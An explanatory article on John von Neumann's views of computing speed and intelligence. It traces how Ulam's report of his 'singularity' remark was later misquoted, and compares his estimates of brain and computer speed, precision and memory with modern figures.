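# Von Neumann on computing speed and intelligence, and the later debate on the singularity

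## What is the dispute about speed and intelligence?

John von Neumann (1903–1957), a Hungarian-American mathematician who helped design the modern computer, appears early in most histories of the idea that machines might out-think people. Writers commonly credit him with being the first to talk about a technological singularity, a supposed point at which technological change becomes so fast or so deep that human affairs cannot continue as before. They also commonly credit him with the view that speed alone does not make a machine intelligent.

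Both attributions to von Neumann need care. His remark about a singularity is known only through his friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who summarized a conversation with him in one sentence of an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958). The view about speed is an interpretation of von Neumann's work, and has to be checked against his papers and lectures to see how far they support it. Some later interpretations go much further. Végh (2024), in *Miért ellenzi Neumann János a gépi tanulás gyorsítását?*, asks why von Neumann opposes speeding up machine learning, although von Neumann died decades before anyone trained a model of today's kind.

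Both sides of the debate on the singularity can cite von Neumann. People who expect a singularity have often pointed to the rising speed of computers as a reason, and people who doubt it reply that speed is not the same as ability.

Von Neumann grew up in Budapest, the eldest son of a banker. He took a degree in chemical engineering in Zurich and a doctorate in mathematics in Budapest at about the same time, and by 1927 he was a lecturer in Berlin. He first came to Princeton in 1930, and three years later he joined the Institute for Advanced Study there as the youngest member of its permanent faculty. By then he was well known for his work on set theory, algebra and quantum theory. He came to computers later, through his interest in fluid flow. According to Ulam, the equations of turbulence and shock waves were too difficult to treat analytically, and von Neumann thought numerical work was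 the most promising way to get a feeling for them.

In late 1944 von Neumann became a consultant to the EDVAC, an electronic computer that J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly were developing in Philadelphia, and in the spring of 1945 he wrote the draft report that set out its design. The EDVAC was to be a stored-program computer, which would hold its instructions in the same memory as its data, so that a new task needed only new instructions. All three men contributed, but the draft earned von Neumann most of the credit, according to the American Philosophical Society's *The first stored program for a computer*. Late in life he worked on a theory of automata, his word for any system, living or built, that processes information by rules. Yale invited him to lecture on the computer and the brain in the spring of 1956, but he was too ill to go. He died in Washington on 8 February 1957, aged 53,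 and his unfinished manuscript came out in 1958 as *The Computer & the Brain*.

### What "faster" can mean

Part of the trouble with arguments about speed is that the word covers at least four different changes:

- higher serial speed: the machine performs more operations one after another in a given time;
- more operations side by side: more parts work at once, each at its old pace;
- more compute: the total number of operations spent on a task goes up, perhaps only because the machine runs for a week and not an hour;
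- a better method: the task itself takes fewer operations.

The builders of the first electronic computers had to choose between doing operations quickly one after another and doing many at once. The computer scientist Donald Knuth recounts the choice in *Von Neumann's First Computer Program* (1970). Eckert and Mauchly's ENIAC weighed over 30 tons, had more than 19,000 vacuum tubes and did a great deal in parallel. Long before they finished it, its designers saw that they could use the equipment more efficiently if the digits of a number went through one central circuit in succession. They therefore designed its successor, the EDVAC, to work serially. Von Neumann thought that the brain, by contrast, makes up for slow nerve cells by using vast numbers of them at once.

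Compute is the total number of operations performed, and very different machines can reach the same total. One computer that performs a billion operations a second completes 3.6 trillion in an hour, and so do a thousand computers that each perform a million a second. The thousand computers can match the single computer's time on a task only if the task splits into independent parts. If every step needs the result of the step before, only one of the thousand can work at a time, and the task takes nearly 42 days instead of an hour.

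A better method can greatly reduce the total number of steps, as sorting a list of numbers shows. Insertion sort, the obvious method, goes through the list from left to right and moves each number back past every larger one before it. On a list of *n* numbers in random order this takes about *n*²/4 comparisons, so a list twice as long takes four times the work. Merge sort cuts the list in half, sorts each half the same way, and then combines the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front numbers. A list of a million numbers can be halved only about 20 times, and each round of merging passes over the whole list once. The work therefore grows roughly as *n* log₂ *n*, far more slowly than *n*².

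A teaching example from Washington State University compares a fast machine using the worse method with a slow machine using the better one. Each sorts a list of a million numbers, and insertion sort, the worse method, takes 2*n*² instructions. The middle two rows of the table come from this example, and the outer two follow from the same rates.

| Instructions per second | Method | Total instructions | Time |
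|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | insertion sort | 2 trillion | about 23 days |
| 100 million | insertion sort | 2 trillion | 5.56 hours |
| 1 million | merge sort | about 1 billion | about 17 minutes |
| 100 million | merge sort | about 1 billion | about 10 seconds |

The better machine is 100 times faster with either method, and the better method is about 2,000 times faster on either machine. The slow computer running the better method therefore finishes 20 times sooner, but only because the list is long. If merge sort takes 50 *n* log₂ *n* instructions, the formula behind the billion in the table, the two computers tie at about 38,000 numbers, and the fast one finishes first on shorter lists. Emory University's *What's more important* contains the same puzzle with a machine a million times faster, and the answer again depends on the length of the list.

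Real runs show the same pattern. *Analysis of Algorithms*, a set of Princeton University course notes, reports wristwatch timings of both methods on the same Apple desktop computer. Insertion sort took 5.6 seconds to sort 40,000 numbers and 23 seconds to sort 80,000, the fourfold rise that the formula predicts. Merge sort sorted 4 million numbers in a little over 3 seconds. The notes also explain why waiting for better hardware may not help. A new computer that is ten times as fast tends to have ten times the memory, so its owner gives it a list ten times as long. Insertion sort then needs a hundred times as many comparisons, so the owner waits ten times as long.

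Princeton University tells its students that a faster machine, however, speeds up every program that runs on it, while a better algorithm does not help with some problems. For example, merge sort does not help with weather forecasting.

In practice the four changes are hard to tell apart. If a hundred slow machines each take 10,000 of the million numbers, each finishes its insertion sort in 200 seconds, and merging the results takes a few minutes more. Together the hundred machines perform no more instructions per second than the single fast one, which needed five and a half hours. Sorting a hundred short lists by insertion takes a hundredth of the work of sorting one long list, so most of the apparent gain from extra hardware comes from a better method.

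### Skill at one task and general capability

The Australian National University's *Structured Programming* reports that Knuth credits von Neumann with developing merge sort in 1945. Von Neumann wrote out a sorting program for the EDVAC by hand before the machine existed. Knuth explains that nobody doubted the EDVAC could do arithmetic, so von Neumann chose sorting mainly to test whether its instructions gave enough logical control for complex processes. IBM already made special-purpose sorting machines, so he could also compare the EDVAC's speed with theirs.

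An IBM sorter and an EDVAC might have taken the same time to sort a stack of records and still have differed completely in what else they could do. General capability, or general intelligence, is the ability to solve many kinds of problems, including unfamiliar ones, and any level of skill at a single task is possible without it.

A pocket calculator can multiply two eight-digit numbers in less time than a person needs to write them down, and it makes fewer mistakes, but it cannot plan a journey or find the error in an argument. A chip a thousand times faster would produce the same answers a thousand times sooner, but it would not let the calculator solve any new kind of problem. Larger and more famous machines have had the same limitation. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil remarks in his foreword to the 2012 edition of *The Computer & the Brain* that Colossus, a British code-breaking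 computer of the Second World War, did its one task brilliantly but could not take on another.

Von Neumann insisted that computers must not be "glorified adding machines" with all their operations fixed in advance, according to Invention & Technology's *How Von Neumann Showed The Way*. He was asking for programmability, which is much less than intelligence. A stored-program computer is universal, meaning that with the right program and enough time and memory, it can compute anything that any other computer can, however slowly it runs. The imaginary machine that the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936 is also universal, although it reads and writes one symbol at a time on a paper tape.

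But someone has to supply the program. A universal computer that holds only a sorting program can only sort, like an IBM sorter. To be generally capable, a system would have to handle new kinds of problems before anyone had written out a method for solving them, and it is much less clear what speed contributes to that.

Early enthusiasts were fairly open about the gap between computers' speed and their intelligence. The British mathematician I. J. Good (1959) wrote that many scientists had not begun to suspect that robots might be feasible until electronic computers arrived. He thought the suspicion was justified less by anything close to thinking that programmers had yet achieved than by how quickly and reliably electronics handled information.

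### Two questions

Whether a system can become more capable only by running faster depends largely on whether the test has a time limit. Without one, speed adds nothing, because a slow computer eventually produces every answer that a fast computer with the same program and memory produces. With a one-hour limit, the slower machine in the table can sort about 42,000 numbers by insertion sort, and a machine a hundred times faster can sort about 420,000. Only the faster machine could sort 300,000 records in time, though it would still only be sorting.

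In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) invited readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. He also described a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly than he does, and had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out. The cases differ because the prisoner, unlike the dog, can already reason about locks and guards. Someone who denies that speed could ever turn a dog's mind into a human one may still accept that it would make a capable mind formidable.

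The other question is whether faster machines can set off runaway progress. People use computers to design computers, so an improvement in one generation may speed up the next. In an intelligence explosion, Good's term from the 1960s, machines design more capable machines, which design still more capable ones. In a speed explosion, faster machines shorten the time needed to build still faster ones, but they don't have to become more intelligent. Either process can keep going only if each improvement contributes enough to the next. Vinge expected a singularity, but he also described how it might fail to happen. If nobody managed to automate the design work needed for further improvement, hardware performance could level off, leaving some very powerful machines but no runaway progress.

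An answer to one question does not settle the other. Even if speed never makes a system capable of anything new in kind, faster machines could still shorten every calculation that chip designers wait for, and progress might accelerate with humans still supplying all the ideas. If speed does bring new capability, a runaway could still stall at a bottleneck, which is a step that does not speed up with the others and so limits the overall pace, such as building a factory or waiting for an experiment to finish.

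## What did von Neumann say about a singularity?

Ulam's obituary of von Neumann is 49 pages long and mostly about mathematics. The editors of the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* received it on 8 February 1958, a year to the day after von Neumann's death. The sentence about a singularity is on the fifth page, where Ulam recalls what his friend was like in company. He describes von Neumann's delight in gossip, his caution in judging other scientists, and his conversations that could last for hours.

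Ulam writes that one of these conversations dealt with the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and "changes in the mode of human life". These gave "the appearance of approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs "as we know them" could not go on. Ulam reports nothing more of the conversation. He does not say when in their 25-year acquaintance it took place, which of them introduced the word "singularity", or whether von Neumann believed a singularity was really approaching. His account mentions technology in general, but not computers or intelligent machines. He does not return to the remark when he discusses von Neumann's work on automata thirty pages later.

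Ulam was summarizing von Neumann's remark about a singularity. He used quotation marks when he meant to quote, as he did in the sentence just before, where von Neumann fears that civilization may come to value abstract science less. "The interests of humanity may change," von Neumann told him, and people might lose their present curiosity about science. The two remarks may come from different occasions. Together they read as doubts about whether the present would last, and the quoted one does not fit well with the later picture of von Neumann as a prophet of unlimited progress.

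Ulam did not put the remark about the singularity in quotation marks, so the wording may well be his own. But in the next paragraph he recalls that von Neumann liked to make ironic comments on history and society in mathematical language. It would have been in character for von Neumann to call a turning point in history an essential singularity, as a figure of speech between two mathematicians.

### What an essential singularity is

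The term comes from complex analysis, the study of functions of complex numbers, which have the form *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. A singularity is a point where a function breaks down, for instance because its formula would divide by zero. To classify an isolated singularity at a point *c*, mathematicians write the function near *c* as a sum of powers of (*z* − *c*), allowing negative powers such as 1/(*z* − *c*)².

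- If the sum has no negative powers, the singularity is removable. The formula sin *z*/*z* gives no value at zero, but setting the value there to 1 repairs the function.
- If it has finitely many negative powers, the singularity is a pole. The function grows without limit from every direction, as 1/*z* does near zero.
- If it has infinitely many, the singularity is essential. The standard example is exp(1/*z*), the number *e* raised to the power 1/*z*, which near zero equals 1 + 1/*z* + 1/(2*z*²) + 1/(6*z*³) and so on without end.

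Near an essential singularity the function approaches no limit, finite or infinite. As *z* approaches zero from the right, exp(1/*z*) grows rapidly, from about 22,000 at 0.1 to about 2.7 × 10⁴³ at 0.01. From the left it shrinks towards zero and is about 0.000045 at −0.1. Along the imaginary axis its size stays at 1 while its direction turns faster and faster. The mathematician Émile Picard proved that in any disc around such a point, however small, the function takes every complex value infinitely often, with at most one exception. For exp(1/*z*) the exception is zero. The function equals 1, for example, at 1/(2π*i*), 1/(4π*i*), 1/(6π*i*) and so on, and these points approach zero.

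Taken literally, an essential singularity in history would be a moment at which almost anything could happen, depending on how people approached it. Popular explanations usually describe a pole, which would be a moment of infinite progress. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, illustrates the word with 1/*x*, which grows without limit as *x* shrinks to zero. The steady exponential growth he finds in technology would not produce even a pole, because a quantity that doubles every year is still finite in every year. He concedes that growth rates will stay finite, but argues that they will become so high that people will experience a rupture.

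Ulam hints at a looser meaning on the following page. If mathematicians know the values of a well-behaved function on a small region, they can often work out its values over a much larger one. This is called analytic continuation. Ulam borrows the phrase to explain how von Neumann's enormous knowledge of history shaped his view of future events, "by inducing a sort of analytic continuation". Most of von Neumann's guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War were right, but almost as soon as it ended he wrongly thought a new calamity extremely likely.

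Analytic continuation cannot extend a function through a singularity. If the two metaphors belong together, the remark meant that technology was changing life so fast that the past would soon stop being a guide to the future. It is hard to read more than that into the word "singularity", since Ulam names no quantity that grows, no law of growth and no date.

### The essay von Neumann did write

Von Neumann published his own account of accelerating technology, *Can We Survive Technology?*, in the business magazine *Fortune* in June 1955. In it, he describes a planet that has become too small for its technology. He does not use the word "singularity" or describe a machine that designs another machine.

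Von Neumann argued that the industrial revolution let people carry out large operations more quickly by bringing cheaper energy, easier control and faster communication, each of which made the other two more effective. People mostly used this speed to do bigger things in the same time rather than to finish sooner, because human reaction times and habits fix how long most activities take. As a result, businesses, states and armies came to operate over larger areas. From the middle of the eighteenth century to the early twentieth, room to expand absorbed much of the strain, but by 1955, von Neumann wrote, "we are running out of room".

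The problem had already appeared in war by 1940, when even the larger countries of continental Western Europe were too small to be adequate military units. Von Neumann warned that every existing nation would soon be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900. Even a minor invention in nuclear weapons might now decide a conflict before the other side could develop a response.

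Von Neumann then looked ahead to 1980 and beyond, starting with nuclear energy. Reactors were only about fifteen years old, and engineers had spent most of that time using them to make plutonium rather than power. He thought that in a few decades energy might be as free as "the unmetered air". The larger change would be the transmutation of elements on an industrial scale, which in nature takes place in stars.

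His second example, automation, comes closest to the later debate. He described machines with up to 10,000 vacuum tubes that performed millions of actions a second and made only a few errors a day or week. He expected people to use them to control industrial processes and to help with economic planning. "The sum total of progress in this sphere is explosive," he wrote. The sphere was control, which he saw as basically the communication of information within an organization or a mechanism. His machines performed "regulated, preplanned actions", so people still did the planning. He was describing how quickly methods of control were improving and said nothing about machines becoming intelligent, though the word "explosive" may remind readers of the later phrase "intelligence explosion".

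In *Defense in Atomic War*, a short piece from about the same time, von Neumann estimated that the overall capacity of computers had nearly doubled every year since 1945. Ten doublings make a factor of 1,024, and he called the thousandfold increase astounding. He used it to illustrate how complicated the weapons business had become. Later writers would base predictions of a singularity on this kind of growth, but von Neumann drew no such conclusion in that piece.

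Climate control was the most speculative of his examples in *Fortune*. He wrote that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. Spreading a microscopic layer of colored material over an ice field would make it reflect less sunlight, melt the ice and change the local climate, at a cost comparable to building a railway system. He thought the main difficulty was prediction, which he expected science to overcome soon. Since measures taken in the Arctic might control the weather in temperate countries, climate control would bind nations together more thoroughly than the threat of nuclear war had done, and would also give them new ways to attack one another.

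Having described these dangers, he rejected the obvious remedy of banning the worst technologies. He gave several reasons:

- The branches of science and technology depend on one another so closely that, in the long run, only a halt to all technological progress would work.
- Useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate. Even military secrecy holds for perhaps five years, and a ban would have to last.
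- Any country that broke a ban could gain a military advantage, so someone would have to enforce it worldwide. An authority strong enough to do that could exist only if nations had already settled their conflicts.
- Prohibition goes against the whole spirit of industrial civilization, and people would accept it only after the disasters it was meant to prevent.

Von Neumann thought abolishing war would be better, but he doubted that the revulsion against it would last, since the revulsion after 1918 had not. He concluded that "for progress there is no cure" and that people would have to manage with a long series of small, correct decisions. He took some comfort in humanity having come through earlier tests "after varying amounts of trouble".

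The essay and the conversation overlap. In both, technology is accelerating towards some kind of limit, and von Neumann wrote in *Fortune* that nobody could tell how the crisis would end. But the limit in the essay is the size of the Earth, and he expected people to live through the crisis by inventing new political arrangements. Ulam cites the essay when he discusses von Neumann's hopes for controlling the weather, but he does not connect it with the remark about a singularity. Without a date for the conversation, nobody can say whether it came before or after the essay.

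### How the report became a quotation

Vinge quoted Ulam's sentence in full in his 1993 essay. Kurzweil has printed two shorter versions, one in *The Singularity Is Near* and one in his 2012 foreword to von Neumann's *The Computer & the Brain* (1958). *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) summarized it in a single clause. The review covers the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that equals or exceeds human intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks.

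| Text | How the writer introduces the remark | What approaches, or is, the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Ulam, 1958 | "One conversation centered on" | progress of technology and "changes in the mode of human life" |
| Vinge, 1993 | Ulam "paraphrased John von Neumann as saying" | the same words, with one added hyphen |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | von Neumann "was quoted as saying" | "the ever-accelerating progress of technology" alone |
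| Kurzweil's foreword, 2012 | Ulam "quoted von Neumann as having said" | progress and changes that "give the appearance" |
| Everitt and colleagues, 2018 | von Neumann has "been quoted calling" | "this intelligence explosion" |

Vinge's word "paraphrased" is close to right. He also wrote that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity", which is a little more than Ulam's sentence establishes. But Vinge thought von Neumann had in mind "normal progress, not the creation of superhuman intellect", a caution that later writers tended to omit. For Vinge, superhuman intellect was the essence of the singularity, and without it there would only be a "glut of technical riches".

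Vinge's caution is easy to miss because of how he arranged his essay. He introduces the sentence by remarking that very few people in the 1950s saw the singularity coming, and right after his comment on it he turns to Good's passage on the intelligence explosion. A reader who skims the comment will think that von Neumann and Good foresaw the same event.

When Kurzweil quoted the passage in 2005, he removed the opening words, which turned the topic of a conversation between friends into an assertion by von Neumann. He also replaced the changes in human life with an ellipsis, leaving technology as the only thing approaching a singularity. He then explained that von Neumann was making two observations, the first being that human progress is exponential, multiplying by a constant factor in each period. But "ever accelerating" does not mean exponential. A falling stone accelerates, yet it gains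 the same amount of speed every second. Kurzweil added the exponential law, on which his own forecasts rest.

The 2012 version is in some ways more accurate, because it names Ulam and restores the reference to changes in human life. But it omits the opening of Ulam's sentence, and to keep the rest grammatical Kurzweil changed "which gives" to "give" without marking the alteration. The quotation is therefore a sentence that neither Ulam nor von Neumann is known to have written. Kurzweil's foreword presents it as the first known use of "singularity" for human history and bases the last of five key ideas of the information age on it. Readers now meet the remark at the front of von Neumann's own book on computers and brains, where it looks like part of his thinking about them. The foreword's reading list also wrongly credits von Neumann with *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, a founding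 paper of information theory, although Kurzweil's text correctly assigns it to Claude Shannon.

Everitt and colleagues went furthest. They describe how a self-improving AGI might set off an intelligence explosion, and then state that von Neumann had already called this a singularity. They cite Ulam's obituary of him, but the passage there does not mention machines, and Good's term "intelligence explosion" dates from after von Neumann's death. They therefore credit von Neumann with Good's idea, and their loose explanation of a singularity as "a point where our models break" closely resembles Vinge's definition. The claim is an aside that their argument does not depend on. But many newcomers learn a field's history from literature reviews, and this one gives them a reference that looks exact and does not support the claim.

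### How much credit von Neumann deserves

There is little reason to doubt that the conversation took place. Ulam was a close friend and a careful writer, and the *Fortune* essay independently confirms that von Neumann saw accelerating technology as a crisis. Von Neumann deserves credit for saying so early and for thinking through why neither bans nor any other automatic safeguard would end the crisis.

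There is less support for crediting von Neumann with a theory of self-improving machines. He and Ulam may have talked about computers that day, since "technology" includes them, and in his work on automata von Neumann conjectured a complexity threshold above which machines could build others more complicated than themselves. But no one has reported that he connected that conjecture with a singularity. Ulam names nuclear energy as the technology that von Neumann expected to transform society more than any earlier discovery. As a very young man, von Neumann had already guessed that it would become available in his lifetime and change how people lived, and Ulam recalls this as one of the very few lucky guesses von Neumann ever talked about.

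Vinge was therefore right, as far as the record goes, that von Neumann was not thinking of superhuman intellect. But Vinge's phrase "normal progress" is too mild. In 1955 von Neumann worried that rival nations on a crowded planet were gaining power over its energy, its weather and one another's survival faster than they were learning to govern that power.

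## How did von Neumann compare the speed of computers and brains?

Von Neumann wrote *The Computer & the Brain* in 1955 and 1956. He told readers that he was a mathematician, not a neurologist or psychiatrist, and that he could offer only speculations about how to approach the nervous system. The first half of the book describes computers, and the second compares their parts with those of the brain, first by speed, size and energy use, and then by the kind of work the parts can do together.

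### Time, size and energy

The brain's basic part is the neuron, a nerve cell that receives electrical pulses from other neurons across junctions called synapses. If enough pulses arrive at nearly the same time, the neuron sends its own pulse. Von Neumann treated a pulse as a 1 and its absence as a 0, so he could compare a neuron with a vacuum tube or a transistor, the switching parts of the computers of his day.

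Von Neumann included recovery time when he compared the speed of neurons with that of tubes and transistors, because a machine cannot use a part again until the part has recovered. A pulse that reaches a synapse sets off a new pulse within a few ten-thousandths of a second, but the neuron then needs about 0.015 seconds before it responds normally again. He put the neuron's time at about 10⁻² seconds and that of tubes and transistors at 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ seconds, which made the artificial parts 10⁴ to 10⁵ times faster. This lead was recent, since electromechanical relays, the switches in an earlier generation of computers, took about 10⁻² seconds, about as long as a neuron. He expected components of 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ seconds within another decade.

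Neurons were far smaller than the computer components of the time and used far less energy. Von Neumann estimated that the brain fits about 10¹⁰ neurons into roughly a liter and runs them on about 10 watts. A few thousand transistors, packed as tightly as engineers could then manage, filled a cubic foot or more.

| | Neuron | Tube or transistor | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per action, with recovery | about 10⁻² seconds | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ seconds | artificial parts, by 10⁴ to 10⁵ |
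| Volume per part | 10⁻⁷ cm³ | 10 to 100 cm³ | neurons, by 10⁸ to 10⁹ |
| Power per part | 10⁻⁹ watts | transistor 0.1 watts, tube 5 to 10 watts | neurons, by 10⁸ to 10⁹ |

By these figures, a vacuum tube uses 5 to 10 billion times as much power as a neuron, so the last range fits transistors better than tubes.

A given volume or power supply is enough for about 10⁸ times as many neurons as transistors. Each neuron acts about 10⁴ times less often, so von Neumann concluded that the neurons together perform about 10⁴ times as many actions in the same time. Comparing the energy used per action gives a similar ratio. A neuron that draws 10⁻⁹ watts for 0.015 seconds uses 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ joules, while a transistor that draws 0.1 watts for a microsecond uses 10⁻⁷ joules, almost 7,000 times as much.

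The factor of 10⁴ is rough. Von Neumann divided the low end of one range by the low end of the other, and the high end by the high end. Dividing the low end of each range by the high end of the other, and vice versa, gives a range of 10³ to 10⁵. He also thought he might be undercounting the brain's parts. If a neuron responds to some combinations of synapses and not to others, the synapses are the units to count, and he estimated that this could raise the total by a factor of 10 to 100.

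### Parallel and serial work

Von Neumann expected large, efficient natural automata to be "highly parallel" and large artificial ones to be more serial, because many slow parts work best when run all at once, while a few fast parts can be run in turn. He inferred this from the size and speed of the parts, so his conclusion about computers held only as long as their parts stayed bulky.

Von Neumann warned that serial and parallel work are not freely interchangeable, because some operations have to wait for the results of others. Making such a serial procedure parallel may be impossible, or may require a different method altogether. Making a parallel procedure serial requires more memory, because early results have to be stored until the later ones are ready. He therefore expected artificial automata to need more memory, relative to their work, than natural ones. He also noted that his factor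 of 10⁴ would be a fair measure of merit only if serial and parallel work could replace each other without limit.

When steps must follow one another, a neuron's slower cycle allows far fewer of them. In half a second, a neuron with a cycle of 0.015 seconds can act about 33 times, while a component with a cycle of one microsecond can act 500,000 times. The figure of 33 understates how many steps the brain can take, because a signal passing down a chain of rested neurons need not wait for any of them to recover. In Nautilus' *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?* (2018), the neurobiologist Liqun Luo puts the fastest transmission across a synapse at about a millisecond, which would allow some 500 steps in half a second if the signal lost no time between synapses. The electronic component could still take a thousand times as many.

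Yet a professional tennis player, in Luo's example, can follow a serve of up to 160 miles an hour, run to the right spot and swing the racket within a few hundred milliseconds. Signals pass in sequence from the eye to the brain, spinal cord and muscles, but much of the work within that sequence happens in parallel. Many cells in the retina respond to the ball at once, and the motor cortex later sends commands to the legs, trunk, arms and wrist at the same time.

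### Precision and logical depth

Von Neumann's own text argues from precision that the brain must manage with few successive operations. Both modern forewords to the book say he based this conclusion at least partly on the slowness of neurons. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, in their foreword to the 2000 edition, write that the neuron's slowness and inaccuracy together led him to it. Kurzweil's foreword attributes to him an argument from how quickly people decide, illustrated by a baseball fielder choosing where to throw. That argument is sound, but it is not how von Neumann's text reaches the conclusion.

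Von Neumann used "logical depth" to mean the number of successive steps in a computation, where each step needs the result of the one before. He also used "arithmetical depth", which counts only arithmetic operations such as addition and multiplication. Each of these operations is a long chain of logical steps, so a calculation's logical depth is much greater than its arithmetical depth.

Depth matters because errors grow along the chain of operations. Von Neumann used this to explain why digital computers carried ten or twelve decimal places, even though engineers seldom know their data to better than one part in a thousand. Random rounding errors partly cancel, so *N* operations increase them only by a factor of about √*N*. A machine performing one operation every 20 microseconds for 48 hours would complete about 10¹⁰ operations, enough to multiply the error by 100,000. The greater danger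 is that later operations amplify earlier errors. If each step enlarges an error by only 5 percent, 425 steps enlarge it a billionfold, and a calculation that started with twelve good decimals ends with three.

A nervous system that regulates temperature, pressure and body chemistry has to do some kind of complicated arithmetic, so by the same reasoning it ought to need ten or twelve decimals as well. Von Neumann said this conclusion was worth working out because it was so implausible. Neurons signal the strength of a stimulus by how often they fire, usually between 50 and 200 times a second, and he thought such a code could carry only two or three decimals. He had already noted that this kind of code needs about 100 pulses to express a number to one part in a hundred. A nerve fiber firing 200 times a second would therefore take half a second to transmit a single number that precisely, which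 is too slow for hitting a tennis ball.

Using many neurons together partly makes up for the imprecision of each one. According to Luo's essay, if 100 neurons carry the same quantity, each with an independent error of 1 percent, their average has an error of about 0.1 percent. Working in parallel therefore improves precision as well as increasing the number of actions. But each additional decimal place requires a hundred times as many neurons, whereas by von Neumann's figures a twelve-decimal computer needs about 8 percent more equipment to add a thirteenth.

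If its numbers are this crude, the brain cannot be running long chains of arithmetic. If errors grow by 5 percent a step, an initial error of 1 percent becomes as large as the quantity itself after about 94 steps, and an error in the twelfth decimal place does so after about 566. Von Neumann inferred that whatever "language" the central nervous system uses has less logical and arithmetical depth than ordinary mathematics. In return, the brain gains reliability, because losing one pulse from a long train barely changes its frequency, while losing one from a digital number can turn it into nonsense.

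Von Neumann's example of low depth was the retina, which reorganizes the visual image considerably with only three successive synapses. Luo gives nearly the same number, two to three, and adds that by this point the retina has extracted the ball's location, direction and speed. The retina is a better example of low depth than of the crude pulse code, because most of its neurons do not fire pulses. They send signals that vary continuously in strength and can carry more information.

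Low depth does not rule out long trains of thought either. Ten minutes of mental arithmetic contains about 40,000 cycles of 0.015 seconds. Von Neumann suggested that the mathematics people consciously use may be a secondary language built on the brain's primary one, much as Turing had shown that suitable instructions can make one computer imitate another. The primary language could then have low depth even though people write long proofs. Von Neumann did not explain how the imitation would work.

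Readers disagree about how far von Neumann moved from seeing the brain as a digital machine. The Churchlands conclude that the brain is a "massively parallel analog machine", one that works with continuously varying quantities rather than separate digits. *Von Neumann on the brain*, a commentary on his neurological writings, objects that they put too much weight on the analog features, since he never says that these explain the brain's performance. His text supports the objection on that point, as he called the nervous system digital at first sight and then allowed that it alternates between digital and analog processes. But he described its way of writing numbers as statistical rather than digital, and his argument about depth depends on that description.

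### How much a brain would have to remember

Von Neumann was sure that the nervous system had a large memory, and he admitted that nobody knew where it was. The Greeks had suspected that the mind was in the diaphragm, and he thought his own contemporaries were no better informed. So he estimated what the memory would have to hold rather than what any known organ could hold. A standard sense receptor seemed to take in about 14 distinct impressions a second, which he counted as 14 bits, or binary digits. He allowed 10¹⁰ nerve cells, treated every one of them as a receptor, and took a lifetime of 60 years as 2 × 10⁹ seconds:

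14 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10⁹ = 2.8 × 10²⁰ bits

In modern units this is 35 million terabytes. Large computers of the time held 10⁵ to 10⁶ bits, so on this estimate the brain had more than 10¹⁴ times the memory of a large computer. It had about a million times as many active parts. Von Neumann's own figures therefore do not support his view that the gap in memory was not unreasonably larger than the gap in active parts.

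Two of his assumptions push the total up. He counted all nerve cells as receptors, although most take in nothing from outside, and so got an intake of 1.4 × 10¹¹ bits a second. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that the human senses take in about 10⁹ bits a second. He also assumed that the brain never truly forgets, for which he said there was some evidence. Kurzweil rejects this assumption in his foreword, arguing that people keep only a small fraction of their experiences, and keep it as high-level patterns rather than as a recording. For example, few people can describe the fifth person they passed on their last walk.

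Counting synapses gives a much lower ceiling on the brain's memory. Zheng and Meister multiply 10¹⁴ synapses by about 5 bits each and get roughly 50 terabytes. They call this a vast overestimate because it assumes that every combination of connection strengths would make a viable brain. Olin-Ammentorp's *More than MACs* (2025) allows for up to 10¹⁵ synapses and gets 59 to 590 terabytes. Von Neumann's total is between 60,000 and 600,000 times larger than Olin-Ammentorp's figures, and storing it in 10¹⁴ synapses would require 2.8 million bits per synapse.

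These ceilings depend on the common view that synapses store memories. Cook (2026) disputes this view in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*. In the hippocampus, a region important for memory, most of the small outgrowths that mark synaptic connections are replaced every two weeks, although memories can last a lifetime. Cook speculates that the gene-reading machinery in the cell nucleus stores memories instead. Von Neumann's own list of candidates for how the brain stores memory included genes, along with changing connections and changing thresholds for firing.

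Estimates based on how fast people learn do not depend on knowing where the brain stores memories. An expert typist enters about 10 characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist handles about 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister find similar rates in activities from card memorization to computer games. Cook calculates that a person who absorbed 10 bits every second for 100 years without sleeping would collect less than 4 gigabytes. *An Introductory Review of Information Theory in the Context of Computational Neuroscience* (2011) reports a lower estimate, made by Landauer in 1986, of about 2 bits a second and, after forgetting, about 2 billion bits in a lifetime, or some 240 megabytes. These rates measure what people can show in their behavior. Unconscious learning may add something, but it would have to add several billion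 times as much to reach von Neumann's figure.

The figure was high even for its time. Turing had reported estimates between 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁵ bits, a range quoted in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018).

### Which figures have changed

Artificial components' speed advantage over neurons has grown greatly since von Neumann's comparison. Luo gives a personal computer's speed as 10 billion elementary arithmetic operations a second and a neuron's as at most 1,000, a ratio of 10 million. With von Neumann's slower neuron, which needs 0.015 seconds to recover, the ratio is 150 million. Neurons usually fire more slowly than either figure suggests because they are silent most of the time. Olin-Ammentorp uses an average of 0.7 pulses a second, about a hundredth of the rate that von Neumann's cycle would allow. Von Neumann's factor of 10⁴ in the brain's favor assumed that every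 part was working at its maximum rate.

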